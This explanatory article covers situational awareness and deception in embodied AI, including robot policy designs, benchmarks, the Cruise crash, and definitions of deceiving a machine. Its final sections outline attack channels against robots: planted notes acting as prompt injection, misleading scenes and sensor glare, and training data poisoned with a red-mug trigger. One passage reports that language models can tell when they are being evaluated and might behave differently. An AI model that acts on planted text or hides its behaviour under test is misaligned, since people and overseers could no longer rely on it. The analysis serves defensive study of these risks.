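# Situational awareness and robustness to deception in embodied AI

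## How learning robots are built and directed

Embodied artificial intelligence, or embodied AI, senses and acts in the physical world through a body such as a robot arm, a vehicle or a drone. *Towards General Embodied Intelligence* (Yuan, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes the field as the effort to enable agents to perceive, act and adapt in changing environments, and notes that many existing systems still depend on rigid control programs for one task at a time. Since 2023, developers have increasingly started instead with a model that has already learned from images and text on the web, and trained it further to move a robot, so that one machine can attempt many tasks on request.

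An owner might tell a household robot with two arms on a wheeled base to "clear the table" when the table holds two dirty plates, a half-full glass, a strip of tablets and a handwritten sheet of paper. A person would clear it in two minutes and hardly notice making any decisions. The robot's software has to make several, and its design and training determine which ones it can make.

### The loop of sensing, deciding and acting

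The robot works in a loop. Cameras photograph the table, sensors in the joints measure where the arms are, software turns these readings and the owner's words into a movement, and the motors carry it out. The cameras then photograph a table that the movement has changed, and the loop starts again. The learned function in the middle, which turns observation and instruction into the next action, is the policy. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, a survey of 89 works, write it as

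$$\pi(A_t \mid o_t), \qquad o_t = [I_t, \ell_t, q_t]$$

where $I_t$ stands for the camera images at time $t$, $\ell_t$ for the instruction and $q_t$ for the robot's own posture. The output $A_t$ is a "chunk", a short run of future actions that the robot performs one after another.

Most current policies choose actions using only current inputs. If the owner put the tablets down a minute ago and said "leave those", such a policy has no record of the remark unless somebody repeats it in the instruction. Designers leave out history because long histories take a lot of computation to process and, as Kadam and Parsa note, policies trained on them can learn to rely on cues that do not cause the correct action. A few systems do keep a record. MemER, for example, stores selected camera frames for tasks that require remembering several minutes of events.

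Chunks also delay the robot's response to changes around it. Large models run a few times a second, but smooth motion needs tens of commands a second, so the robot carries out one chunk while the computer prepares the next. One common method, Real-Time Chunking, fixes the actions that will run before the new chunk is ready. If a child reaches for the glass during that interval, the robot still carries out those actions unless a separate safety system stops the arm. The interval can be short. For example, the policy π0 takes 73 milliseconds to compute a chunk on a desktop graphics card.

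### Three designs

The most direct design is the vision-language-action model (VLA), a single model that takes camera images and a written or spoken instruction and outputs robot movements. It is built on a vision-language model, a network that has learned from web data to describe pictures and answer questions about them. RT-2, the first VLA, expressed robot actions as text tokens, the units in which a language model writes. Many newer models instead add a module that refines random noise, step by step, into a smooth trajectory. Some VLAs also have separate slower and faster parts. In *Helix*, the developer Figure describes a VLA for humanoid robots in which the slower part interprets the scene and the faster part turns the result into motor commands 200 times a second. Its successor controls the whole body, and Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* reports a four-minute run in which the robot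 unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher without human help.

A plain VLA turns pixels into motion without listing the objects it is about to take away. Some developers add that step, for example through embodied chain-of-thought, which trains a VLA to write out plans, subtasks and object positions before it moves. According to Kadam and Parsa, this method raised the success rate of the open model OpenVLA by 28 percentage points.

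The second design separates the list from the motion. A planner, which is a language or vision-language model, breaks the request into steps, and other software carries them out. Kadam and Parsa treat this as a policy in two stages, the planner first and the skill second:

$$z_t \sim \pi_{\text{plan}}(\,\cdot \mid \ell_t, I_{0:t}), \qquad A_t \sim \pi_{\text{skill}}(\,\cdot \mid z_t, q_t, I_t)$$

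The intermediate $z_t$ might be the phrase "pick up the nearer plate", a path drawn on the image or a picture of the goal. Its advantage is that people can read and correct it. But the instruction $\ell_t$ enters only the first stage. The skill that closes the gripper receives only the phrase and the current image, so it cannot detect that the planner misinterpreted the owner's words. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, general models from autumn 2026, use a related method in which they plan the task, then write and run code that controls the arm. Google has not published a detailed account of how they do this.

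In the third design, a world model helps the policy by predicting how an action will change the scene. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) distinguishes systems that combine prediction with action generation from explicit planners, which pass a subgoal or trajectory to a separate executor. In one form of explicit planning, the computer proposes several movements, predicts the scene each would produce, and executes the movement whose predicted scene is closest to a picture of the goal. *WorldScape Policy 2.0* (2026) cites V-JEPA 2-AC, a world model that learned mostly from video and needed little robot data, as evidence that planning towards a goal image can work. DreamZero, which takes the combined approach, predicts video and actions together about seven times a second. After each chunk, it replaces its predicted frames with real ones so that errors do not accumulate. World models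 can also help improve a policy before the robot moves, and *World-Action Models for Robot Learning and Control* (2026) lists systems that do this through practice in an imagined environment.

Prediction has drawbacks, because models that start from video know less about language than models that start from captioned images and take more computing power to run. Prediction is also still rare among robots that follow instructions. Of the 22 main VLAs that Kadam and Parsa compare, only two predict future observations. The other 20 may well avoid knocking over a glass, but they don't produce a forecast of the spill that anyone could check.

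### Learning from demonstrations

Most policies learn by imitation. A person steers the robot by remote control while a computer records, instant by instant, what the cameras showed and how the arms moved. Training then adjusts the network until its output for each recorded observation comes close to the recorded action. In the simplest version, behavioural cloning, the quantity to minimise is

$$\mathbb{E}_{(o_t,\,a_t)\sim D}\big[\mathcal{L}(\pi(o_t),\, a_t)\big]$$

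where $D$ is the collection of demonstrations and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the gap between the policy's action and the person's. Nothing in the expression refers to whether the plate reached the sink, or to why the person left the tablets alone. If no demonstration table ever had tablets on it, the data contain no lesson about them.

Developers address this mainly by training on more, and more varied, data. RT-1, a forerunner of the VLAs, learned from about 130,000 episodes on 13 robots of one type, and π0 learned from about 10,000 hours of data. For its successor π0.5, the company Physical Intelligence combined about 400 hours from mobile robots in real homes with recordings from stationary robots, laboratory data, verbal instructions from human supervisors and web examples such as image captions. Kadam and Parsa report that when the company left out one source at a time, data from other robots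 and places proved important for performance in unseen homes. Web data helped mainly with unfamiliar objects, and its effect on overall success was not statistically significant, which is a reason for caution about the common claim that knowledge from the web simply carries over to the robot.

Video of people is another source of training data, and collecting it requires no robot. Figure's *Project Go-Big* reports robots that navigate cluttered rooms after training only on video from a human's point of view. Some developers also let the robot practise. In RECAP, a method that Physical Intelligence used for laundry folding, espresso making and box assembly, a second network estimates how much better or worse than expected each action turned out, and the policy learns from the estimate. The training therefore takes account of outcomes, but only those that someone thought to score. RECAP roughly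 halved the failure rate on the hardest of these tasks.

Robots can practise cheaply in simulation, where a program computes how objects would move and what the cameras would show. The humanoid model GR00T N1 was trained partly on 780,000 simulated trajectories, and Qwen-VLA partly on 7.2 million. Simulation also makes tests repeatable, because a program can recreate the same scene a thousand times without breaking anything, and software can check the result. It is less certain how far such results hold for real robots. Scores in SimplerEnv, which simulates two real robot set-ups, correlated strongly with real scores, but few other projects have measured this correlation.

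*LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) introduced 130 simulated manipulation tasks in which an arm follows written instructions, such as putting a bowl in a drawer, with 50 human demonstrations for each. It has become the test that VLA developers report most often, and recent models score between 97% and 99%.

Those scores need careful interpretation because the test tasks closely resemble the training tasks. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) explain in *LIBERO-PRO* that a test task usually keeps the instruction, visual setting, objects and success condition of a training task, and changes only the starting positions, by amounts that are hard to see. A policy can do well by replaying what it learned, and scores above 90% fall to zero on some altered versions. Liu and colleagues built LIBERO to study how a robot learns a series of tasks without forgetting earlier ones, so it makes sense for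 the benchmark to return to tasks the robot has practised. But it is a weak measure of general competence because it leaves out distribution shift, a difference between the conditions a model trained on and those it meets.

Homes expose robots to a lot of distribution shift. In September 2026 Figure tried to measure its effect on Helix 2.5, a policy first trained on a large collection of recorded human behaviour. Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) describes the design. The robot tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds in 30 homes around San Francisco that had contributed no data, using toys, towels and bedding that were not in the task training. The company fixed the software and scoring rules beforehand, gave no credit for partial work and counted any safety intervention as a failure. The robot completed 56% of trials. An identical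 network trained on the same task demonstrations, but without the earlier training, completed 9%. Леви's *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении*, in Kommersant, gives the robot's count as 237 successes in 420 attempts.

These are the company's own figures, and Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that they had no independent peer review. The trial's design is still far more demanding than a standard LIBERO run. The 9% is perhaps the more instructive number, because demonstrations from one set of places, on their own, carried over poorly to another. However, the three chores stayed the same throughout the trial, and by the published accounts nobody in the homes tried to mislead the robot.

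### Where such robots work in late 2026

Factories have by far the most robots, though few of them learn in this way. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* cites the International Federation of Robotics' count of five million industrial robots of all kinds in 2025. It also describes a ten-month pilot at BMW's plant in South Carolina, where Figure's earlier humanoid placed more than 90,000 metal parts for welding, behind added safety barriers. Commercial services have also begun to appear. *Robot.com Launches R-noid* (2026), a developer's announcement, offers a two-armed wheeled robot for packing, picking and folding that runs on the VLA π0.7. In homes, people still control the robots much of the time. According to SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, 1X's humanoid NEO is sold with the ability to do only basic chores on its own, and an employee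 in a virtual-reality headset guides it remotely through unfamiliar work at a time the owner has booked. Tau Robotics cleans flats in San Francisco with eight humanoids that human operators direct in real time, according to TecnoAndroid's *Tau Robotics, umanoidi che puliscono casa gratis a San Francisco*. The robots had completed nearly 100 visits by the end of October. The Chinese firm GigaAI planned 100 pilot units for its employees' homes, but in Fast Company's *China is deploying the first home cleaning humanoid robot butlers*, the robot designer Mark Rolston said that a humanoid in a home in 2026 "won't get anything done". Figure's trial suggests that a humanoid can at least handle towels.

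### Four places where clearing a table can go wrong

Engineers often sort a robot's failures by component. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides the loop into five points where a disturbance can enter: vision, language, the robot's sense of its own posture, the execution of actions, and the environment. This helps engineers find the part that needs repair, but it does not separate a robot that failed to detect the tablets from one that detected them and treated them as rubbish. Judging whether the robot at the table was aware of its situation requires that distinction, so it helps to sort its errors differently.

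The robot can fail because its cameras miss something. A clear glass on a pale cloth has little contrast in an image, and a plate can hide the tablets completely. Anything the cameras miss is absent from $I_t$, and later steps can recover it only from memory, which most policies lack.

A robot whose cameras register everything can still be wrong about what the scene means. "Clear the table" covers dirty plates, almost never covers medicine, and covers a half-full glass only if its owner has finished with it. The robot cannot tell from the image alone whether the owner has finished. It also needs context, which is the facts about a scene, its people and its history that determine whether an action is right.

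The sheet of paper lies partly under the glass, and pulling it out will spill the glass over the tablets. A policy without a world model avoids this only if its training happened to favour lifting the glass first. With a world model, the robot could predict what would happen if it moved the paper or the glass first and compare the results before acting, provided the model predicts liquids correctly.

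The last place is whom the robot believes, where "believe" means only that a statement changes what the robot does. The handwriting on the paper reads "throw everything away", and a visitor calls from the sofa that the tablets belong in the bin. The operator, whose instructions the robot should follow, has said neither. The policy's input has one field for an instruction, $\ell_t$, and none for the speaker's identity, so the visitor's sentence arrives in the same form as the operator's would. The handwriting comes in through the camera as part of $I_t$, and the model may well have learned to read from its earlier training on web images.

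## What situational awareness means for a robot

Situational awareness is a concept from aviation. American fighter crews back from Korea and Vietnam reportedly used the phrase for the factor that decided air combat, and researchers who study how people operate machines took it up in the 1980s. Most later work relies on the engineer Mica Endsley's account in *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (1995), in which a person perceives the relevant elements of a scene, comprehends what they mean for the task, and projects what they will do next. Endsley had human operators in mind, and treated attention and working memory as the main limits on how much of a situation they can grasp. The concept has since spread to machines, and IEEE's reference page *Situational Awareness* lists autonomous systems among the fields that build on it.

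Endsley's three levels match the first three of the four places where clearing the table can go wrong. The fourth, whom the robot believes, doesn't have its own level because a false statement can cause errors at any of the three.

### The three levels at the table

Perception at the table means detecting the plates, the glass, the tablets and the paper, and locating each one. This depends on the cameras and the part of the network that turns pixels into usable features. A tester could move the tablets, dim the lights or partly cover them with a plate, and check each time whether the software can still locate the tablets. If the robot has a separate object detector, the tester can simply read its output. With a plain vision-language-action (VLA) model, the tester has to infer from the arm's movements what the network detected.

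Comprehension means connecting those objects to the request, so that the robot clears the plates and leaves the medicine. This has to come from the underlying vision-language model in a VLA and from the planner in a two-stage system. Some of it requires memory in either design. One good test uses pairs of scenes that look almost the same but require different actions. If the robot leaves a full strip of tablets and throws away an empty one, its behaviour depends on something closer to the object's meaning than to its outline. The section on performing a task and understanding it covers experiments of this kind.

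Projection means anticipating that pulling the paper will tip the glass. If the robot has a world model, a tester can stop it just before it moves, save the forecast, then let the scene play out and compare the forecast with what happens. (The section on the side effects of an action covers such experiments.) But a correct forecast is not enough to protect the tablets. Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, points out that a model of the world can predict what might happen without determining what the machine should do. Another part of the software has to rank a wet strip of tablets as worse than a slow clean-up.

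### Freezing the simulation

Endsley also devised the best-known way to measure awareness in people, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT. A pilot flies a simulator. At a moment the pilot cannot foresee, the experimenter freezes it, blanks the displays and asks questions, such as where the nearest aircraft is, whether it is a threat and where it will be in a minute. The simulator holds the true state of the scene, so the experimenter can mark the answers. In its simplest form the score at time $t$ is the share of correct ones:

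$$S_t = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\hat{a}_i = a_i(s_t)\big]$$

Here $s_t$ is the true state, $a_i(s_t)$ the right answer to question $i$, and $\hat{a}_i$ the pilot's answer. For questions about the future, the experimenter must also work out from $s_t$ what would have happened next.

In Gilson, Garland and Koonce's 1994 conference volume, *Situational Awareness in Complex Systems*, the air traffic specialist Lloyd Hitchcock reports that Endsley's "snapshots" of pilots' mental models correlated with success in simulated or real air combat, though he gives no figures. He is uneasy about the method because it compares the pilot's picture of the world with the experimenter's, so it relies on the experimenter to ask about the right things and measure them in the right terms. He notes that even altitude can mean height above the ground or above the sea.

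His worry also applies to the robot. A simulator records the position of the glass to the millimetre, but it has no information about whether the owner has finished drinking unless a researcher adds it. A comprehension score therefore always depends partly on what its designers thought the robot should take into account when acting.

Freezing a robot is otherwise simpler than freezing a pilot, since a program can stop, answer questions and resume from the same state. The difficulty is finding something that can answer. A researcher can ask a planner what is on the table. With a VLA, the researcher could ask the vision-language model inside it, but a correct answer would show only that the network can describe the tablets. The tablets might still have no effect on how the arm moves. The researcher could also train a small classifier, known as a probe, to detect from the network's internal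 signals whether tablets are present. A successful probe shows that the signals contain this information. To find out whether the policy uses it, the researcher has to alter those signals and see if the arm takes a different path.

A low score can have two different causes. In a commentary in Garland and Endsley's *Experimental Analysis and Measurement of Situation Awareness* (1995), Charles Billings uses his colleague Richard Pew's distinction between ideal, attainable and actual awareness. Ideal awareness matches the real situation completely, and nobody has it. Attainable awareness is what a perfect observer could work out from the information available, and actual awareness is what the operator has. If a plate hides the tablets completely, even a perfect observer of the camera images could not know about them, and the robot needs a better view. If the tablets are in plain sight and the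 robot sweeps them into the bin, its actual awareness has fallen short of attainable awareness, so a second camera won't help.

### Other meanings of the term

In computing, "context-aware" usually describes a program that adapts to a few facts such as the time, the place or the user's identity. For example, a context-aware phone might mute itself in a cinema. Such a program need not track a changing scene or anticipate anything, and a robot could have many such facts and still pull the paper from under the glass.

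Some researchers have tied situational awareness to consciousness. One chapter in the volume edited by Gilson and colleagues defines it as a form of consciousness directed at the outside world. For robots, a functional definition is enough. A robot is situationally aware if the relevant facts are available to it and shape what it does. Whether it also has subjective experience is a separate question that no test in this field addresses.

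In AI safety, "situational awareness" also means a model's knowledge about itself and its circumstances, including that it is a model and that somebody may be testing it. To examine part of this, Needham and colleagues asked language models to tell test transcripts from records of ordinary use in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.83 and a human comparison group 0.92. The ability matters because a model that recognises a test could behave differently during it. This kind of awareness is independent of Endsley's levels. A model might recognise a laboratory kitchen as a test and still misjudge the glass, and a robot could clear the table flawlessly with no information about what kind of thing it is.

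### Is the concept circular?

Suppose the robot throws the tablets away and an engineer explains that it lacked situational awareness. If the engineer's only evidence is that the tablets are in the bin, the explanation is just another name for the mistake. The psychologist John Flach raised this objection in 1995, when the concept was becoming popular, and Billings accepted it in Garland and Endsley's volume. He held that awareness is an abstraction that is useful for marking out a problem, but that investigators should not use it to explain a human error.

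In 2004, Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel classed situational awareness with other "folk models" in the study of human error, terms that sound explanatory because everyone already partly understands them. Such terms can be stretched to cover almost any accident, and it is hard to say what evidence could count against them. Early definitions varied enough to give this complaint some support. Hitchcock's survey in Gilson and colleagues includes writers who called situational awareness a skill, a kind of knowledge and a "sixth sense".

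Endsley replied to critics in a 2015 article on misconceptions about the concept. She did not intend the levels as a fixed sequence. For example, someone who expects a glass of water to go with medicine will look for the tablets before seeing them. Her model also separates awareness, as a state of knowledge, from the decisions and actions that follow. A pilot can understand a situation fully and still choose badly, or miss half of it and succeed by luck. This separation answers the charge of circularity, because a freeze test measures knowledge before the outcome is known, and scores that failed to predict performance would count against the concept.

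The circularity can therefore be avoided, but only by measuring awareness. How well the scores predict performance is less certain than it might appear. A later meta-analysis by Endsley found strong links between measures of awareness and performance, but it included only statistically significant positive correlations, so it was almost certain to find such links.

Recorded internal states should weaken the objection for machines, and in some systems they do. An investigator can read what an object detector produced two seconds before an accident without reference to the accident. They can also rerun those two seconds with one value corrected to see whether the outcome changes, which nobody can do with a pilot.

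This works best when the software has parts with known jobs. In an end-to-end policy, millions of numbers change at every step and none is labelled "medicine". Researchers have to decide what to look for, and a probe can find traces of a fact that the policy never uses. It is also circular to credit a robot with awareness because it succeeded, and this is perhaps the more common mistake, since demonstrations show far more successes than failures. Sifakis similarly criticises current studies for judging a system's cognitive properties by its behaviour, when in his view those properties depend on how the system uses its knowledge to reach decisions. The objection is therefore weaker for a machine with readable parts, but it keeps most of its force for an end-to-end policy until researchers have probed the policy and intervened on it.

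### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of one of the taxis. The taxi struck her, stopped, and then drove on with her trapped underneath. She survived with severe injuries.

The fullest evidence comes from an investigation that Cruise (2024) commissioned and published, with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. Cruise supplied the data, and the public version is heavily redacted. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, judged the car's design more harshly but reconstructed the events from the same material, so the two accounts' agreement on most facts isn't independent confirmation. The times below are in seconds before or after the taxi hit her and follow Koopman's reconstruction.

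| Time (s) | Event |
|---|---|
| −38.3 | The taxi's software starts tracking the pedestrian |
| −7.9 | She steps into the crosswalk against the signal |
| −5.3 | She leaves the taxi's lane and enters the Nissan's |
| −4.8 | The software's predicted paths for her and the Nissan are consistent with a collision |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph (35 km/h) |
| −2.0 | Steady tracking of her ends; correct detections continue on and off until −0.3 |
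| −0.78 | She lands in the taxi's lane, about 21 feet (6.5 m) ahead |
| −0.25 | The software sends braking and steering commands |
| 0 | The taxi hits her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h) |
| 1.78 | The taxi stops |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 m) |
| 8.8 | It stops for good, with a rear wheel on her legs |

Exponent found that the taxi correctly detected, classified and tracked both the woman and the Nissan until the Nissan hit her. A neural network forecast where each would go, and the planning software checked whether either path conflicted with the taxi's own, but not whether the woman and the Nissan might collide with each other. Koopman (2024), in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, infers that the software could not represent such a collision or predict where it would send her. This was a failure of projection, and it occurred nearly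 five seconds before the taxi reached her.

It is less clear how much that failure mattered. Exponent concluded that the taxi might have hit her even if it had reacted to the first collision, and that a reasonable human driver probably would have hit her too. The conclusion about the taxi is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own calculation that braking as late as 0.78 seconds before impact would have avoided contact. The Nissan had hit her more than two seconds before that. Koopman also notes that the taxi had earlier more than doubled its speed while she was crossing its lane, because the network predicted that she would be clear in time. California's road rules require drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. This may not have been an isolated case, since the federal road safety agency NHTSA identified two public reports of Cruise vehicles encroaching on people in crosswalks.

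The reason the taxi moved again is better established. After a collision, its software chose a response based partly on where the impact had occurred, which it inferred from the last tracked position of the object it had hit. The woman was lying so close to the front of the car that its lidar, which measures distance with laser light, could detect only one raised leg, bent towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and classified the frontal collision as a side impact. For a side impact, Cruise's rules called for pulling over to the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop. The taxi was already in that lane, but its digital map mislabelled the lane's edge, so it moved again to try to reach it.

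Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), filed with the regulator five weeks after the crash, attributes the movement to the same misclassification. The taxi stood still for about a twentieth of a second before it moved. It had requested remote help, but as Koopman notes, its design allowed it to pull over without waiting for a reply.

The taxi drove on because its software had located her incorrectly. Exponent rejected the explanation that it did so because the software no longer classified her as a person. The collision software treated every object other than a motor vehicle or something similarly large as a vulnerable road user, so losing the label "pedestrian" did not change the response.

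That could fairly be called a perception failure, since a wrong position led to everything after it, but the car had other evidence. Moments earlier, its software had tracked a pedestrian into a collision a few feet away. The front wheel ran over her hard enough to trigger the anti-lock brakes. A side camera had her lower legs in view the whole time, and the software briefly detected them but didn't classify or track them. Once the car was moving, her body made a wheel spin. The software eventually stopped the car because of the mismatch between the wheels, as it would for a mechanical fault. It never combined these signals to conclude that somebody was under the car.

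In Pew's terms, the taxi's actual awareness fell far short of what was attainable, so the level that failed after the impact was comprehension. Exponent held that an attentive human driver would have known they had hit something and would not have driven on without investigating. Remote staff in Arizona apparently understood what had happened within seconds of seeing the video. According to interview notes in Cruise's investigation, one of them saw the woman flung onto the bonnet and could "see and hear the bumps", though the investigators could not interview the staff themselves to confirm this. By the time the staff connected, the taxi was already pulling over.

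This diagnosis is not circular because it does not depend on the dragging. The software recorded a side impact before the car moved again, and that record would have been wrong even if the car had stayed still. Investigators could find the error because Cruise's software handled perception, prediction and planning separately. If the taxi had used a single network from camera to steering wheel, they might have had little to examine beyond the video and the car's movements.

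The levels also help in judging the repair. Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles, updated the collision detection subsystem, and told the regulator that with the update, the taxi would have remained stationary on 2 October. The update addresses what the car did after it hit her. Cruise described no change in the recall that would let the software anticipate a collision between two other road users. Koopman regards such a collision as quite foreseeable, but Cruise staff had called it an "insane hypothetical" in their first analysis.

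## What counts as deceiving a robot

The Cruise taxi acted on a false position for the pedestrian, but nobody had tried to mislead it. By contrast, if the visitor on the sofa wants the owner's tablets gone and tells the robot that they belong in the bin, most people would say that the visitor is trying to deceive it. But the usual definition of deception requires a victim with beliefs, and a robot may not have any.

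### The argument that nobody can deceive a robot

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), James Edwin Mahon gives the traditional definition of deceiving as intentionally causing a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. This covers much more than lying, which requires a statement to someone the liar takes to be a person. Mahon lists robots, along with goldfish and dogs, among the things nobody can lie to. Someone can deceive without words, by packing a suitcase in view of a thief to suggest that the house will be empty, or with a true remark that invites a false conclusion. An attempt counts as deception only if it succeeds, so if the thief sees through the suitcase, the householder has only tried to deceive. Researchers who report an attack success rate make the same distinction when they count only the trials in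 which the attempt worked.

The traditional definition applies to anything capable of belief, possibly including chimpanzees and infants. The argument for leaving robots out runs as follows:

1. To deceive something is to cause it to hold a false belief.
2. Only something with a mind can hold a belief.
3. A robot has no mind.
4. So nobody can deceive a robot.

The Law Commission, which proposes legal reforms in England and Wales, reasoned in *Fraud* (2002) that a machine has no mind, so it cannot believe that anything is true or false and cannot be deceived. Under English law at the time, someone who paid for an online service with another person's card details might therefore have committed no offence, although dishonestly using the same card in front of a shop assistant was a crime.

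The Commission considered extending "deception" to cover machines. Forgery law already had a similar rule for false documents made so that a machine would respond to them as if they were genuine. But the Commission found the idea too artificial, and instead proposed a new offence of obtaining services dishonestly that required no deception. Parliament included such an offence in the Fraud Act 2006. As the Home Office's *Fraud Act 2006* (2006) explains, the Act also made clear that a person can make a false representation to a machine, for example by typing a number into a chip-and-PIN terminal. Prosecutors still have to prove that the defendant was dishonest and meant to gain, cause a loss or avoid paying, but they no longer have to show that the defendant deceived anyone. This is a sensible way to punish fraud, but it doesn't help an engineer work out what a false input did to a robot.

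One reply to the argument is that there is always a deceived human behind the machine. The campaign group Liberty said roughly this to the Law Commission, and was the only one of 28 respondents on the issue to disagree with the Commission's approach. The reply works for a guard who relies on an alarm, but it fails if the visitor persuades the robot to throw away the tablets while the owner is out, because nobody has to believe anything false when the robot throws them away.

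Another reply is to reject the third premise. *AI Deception* (2023), a survey of AI systems that mislead people, describes the functionalist view that a system has beliefs if its functional capabilities are complex enough, and notes that whether today's systems have beliefs is controversial. Testers can't wait for philosophers to settle that, so changing the first premise is more practical.

### A definition that works without beliefs

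Biologists had the same difficulty with animals. Fallis and Lewis, in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, point out that the traditional definition excludes fireflies and butterflies, which have simply evolved to mislead predators or prey. Searcy and Nowicki (2005), in *The Evolution of Animal Communication*, use a definition that mentions no mental states, adapted from Robert Mitchell's 1986 definition. Under their definition, deception occurs when a receiver registers a signal Y and responds in a way that benefits the signaller and would be appropriate if Y meant X, but X is not the case. For example, a bird gives an alarm call with no predator nearby, its rivals flee, and it gets the food. Observers can work out what the call means because birds usually give it when there is a predator and listeners respond by fleeing.

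*AI Deception* (2025), a later survey, applies this approach to AI systems that mislead people. When people mislead robots, only half of the biologists' change is needed, because the robot may lack beliefs but the visitor plainly has intentions. Searcy and Nowicki require a benefit to the signaller to separate deceit from error. Intention is a better test when the signaller is a person, since a prankster or a safety tester may gain nothing when the tablets go in the bin, and an operator may happen to gain from an honest mistake.

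A person therefore deceives a robot by arranging what it senses or is told so that it acts as if something false were true. Using $\pi$ for the policy as before, the effect on the robot can be written as

$$\pi(o_m) = a^*(w'), \qquad \pi(o_0) \neq a^*(w'), \qquad w' \neq w$$

Here $w$ is the true state of the world, $w'$ is a false one, and $a^*(w')$ is the action that would be right if $w'$ were true. The robot receives $o_m$ after the person has interfered and would otherwise have received $o_0$. The second condition excludes cases where a visitor's lie made no difference because the robot was about to bin the tablets anyway. The person must also have meant to mislead the robot, which measurements of the robot cannot establish.

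An obvious worry is that almost any wrong action would be right in some imaginary world. Binning the tablets is correct if they are out of date, if the owner has asked for it, or if they are sweets that fell on the floor. Mitchell's approach helps here, since a signal means whatever it usually accompanies. For a learned policy, the demonstrations record what usually accompanied what, and a tester can vary one cue at a time to find out which of them the action depends on. Some attacks won't fit any false state at all. If a printed pattern makes the arm thrash about, that is sabotage, because thrashing about would not be right in any world. A pattern that makes a detector miss a person does count as deception. (The section on misleading objects, images and signs reports how well such patterns work.)

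The definition also covers very simple machines. Someone who holds a candle to a thermostat deceives it, and so does someone who puts a foreign coin in a vending machine. This seems harmless, as long as nobody concludes that a machine understands anything because it can be deceived.

Some signals only make a false state more likely. A robot's software might give a 90% probability that a strip contains medicine, and a misleading label might reduce it to 60%, which could be enough to change what the arm does. The philosopher Brian Skyrms, whose analysis Fallis and Lewis criticise, counts a signal $m$ as misleading in the true state $s$ if

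$$P(s \mid m) < P(s) \quad \text{or} \quad P(s' \mid m) > P(s') \ \text{ for some false state } s'$$

They consider Skyrms's rule too broad. They imagine an animal species with three equally common types of female: land-dwelling, amphibious and aquatic. An amphibious female signals, in effect, "I live on land or I'm amphibious". The signal is true, and it raises the probability of the right answer from 1/3 to 1/2. Skyrms's rule counts it as misleading because it also raises the probability that she lives on land by the same amount. By the same rule, a truthful label reading "not sweets" would mislead a robot that was undecided between painkillers, vitamins and sweets. A better test is whether the signal left the robot's estimate as a whole further from the truth. If the software outputs probabilities, a tester can check this directly.

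### Mistakes, hidden objects and break-ins

Robots often act on false information when nobody has deceived them. Mahon's example of a misleading appearance is a white object that looks red in a certain light, and evening sun could similarly make the tablets look like sweets. A packet design that was not in the training data is a case of distribution shift. Dried soup on the camera lens is a sensor failure.

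Causes of failure such as distribution shift lie in the robot or its surroundings, while deception also depends on a person's intent, so one event can involve both. A visitor who has noticed that the robot doesn't recognise a certain packet can move the tablets into that packet to mislead the robot. The robot then fails because of distribution shift, and the visitor has also deceived it.

Philosophers disagree about whether concealment is deception. Suppose someone hides part of a newspaper to stop a friend learning of an earthquake. Some call this deception, while others, including Mahon in earlier work, say it only keeps the friend ignorant, because the friend has not acquired a false belief. For a robot, the answer can depend on how it handles missing information. Suppose the visitor lays a napkin over the tablets. If the robot lifts the napkin to check, or asks about it, then it was only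 ignorant, but if it throws away the napkin and everything under it, it has acted as if nothing were there, and the visitor has deceived it.

Many philosophers hold that a deceiver has to work through evidence. In one of the examples Mahon discusses, Andrew makes Ben believe in vampires by operating on his brain. On this view, Andrew hasn't deceived Ben, but he would have if he had convinced him with a bogus book about vampires. By the same reasoning, an intruder who breaks into a robot's computer and replaces the commands to its motors has taken control of the robot without deceiving it.

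The Law Commission thought a similar distinction absurd for the purposes of theft, since a thief steals the contents of a vending machine whether he uses a foreign coin or a screwdriver. The distinction matters more to engineers because the remedies differ. Passwords and signed software updates can keep out the intruder, but they don't stop the visitor from lying to the robot through its microphone, which is designed to receive speech.

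### Who deceives, and through which channel

*Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo et al., 2026) surveys 58 attacks and 61 defences and sorts the attacks by where they enter the system. The entry point is the first place where an attacker makes information untrustworthy, whatever the technique. Prompt injection, for example, can come from the user, a screen in the room, a retrieved document or another robot. An attack enters through the scene if the robot reads a planted note correctly but wrongly treats it as a command, and through the sensors if the attacker disturbs the camera's pixels.

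Their list has twelve entry points, and some, such as direct tampering with motor commands, are not deception as defined here. Five broader channels are enough to sort the cases at the table.

| Channel | What someone does | What the robot acts as if | Who can usually do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor signal | Aims a lamp so that glare hides the tablets | Nothing is there | Bystander, owner of the space |
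| Arrangement of the scene | Drops the full strip among empty wrappers | The strip is rubbish | Bystander, owner of the space |
| Visible text | Leaves a note reading "throw everything away" | The operator wants this | Bystander, owner of the space |
| Instruction | Says that the tablets are out of date | The tablets are useless | Operator, or a bystander if the robot does not check who is speaking |
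| Training data | Adds demonstrations in which a red mug always goes with binned medicine | A red mug marks medicine as rubbish | Supplier of the model or data |

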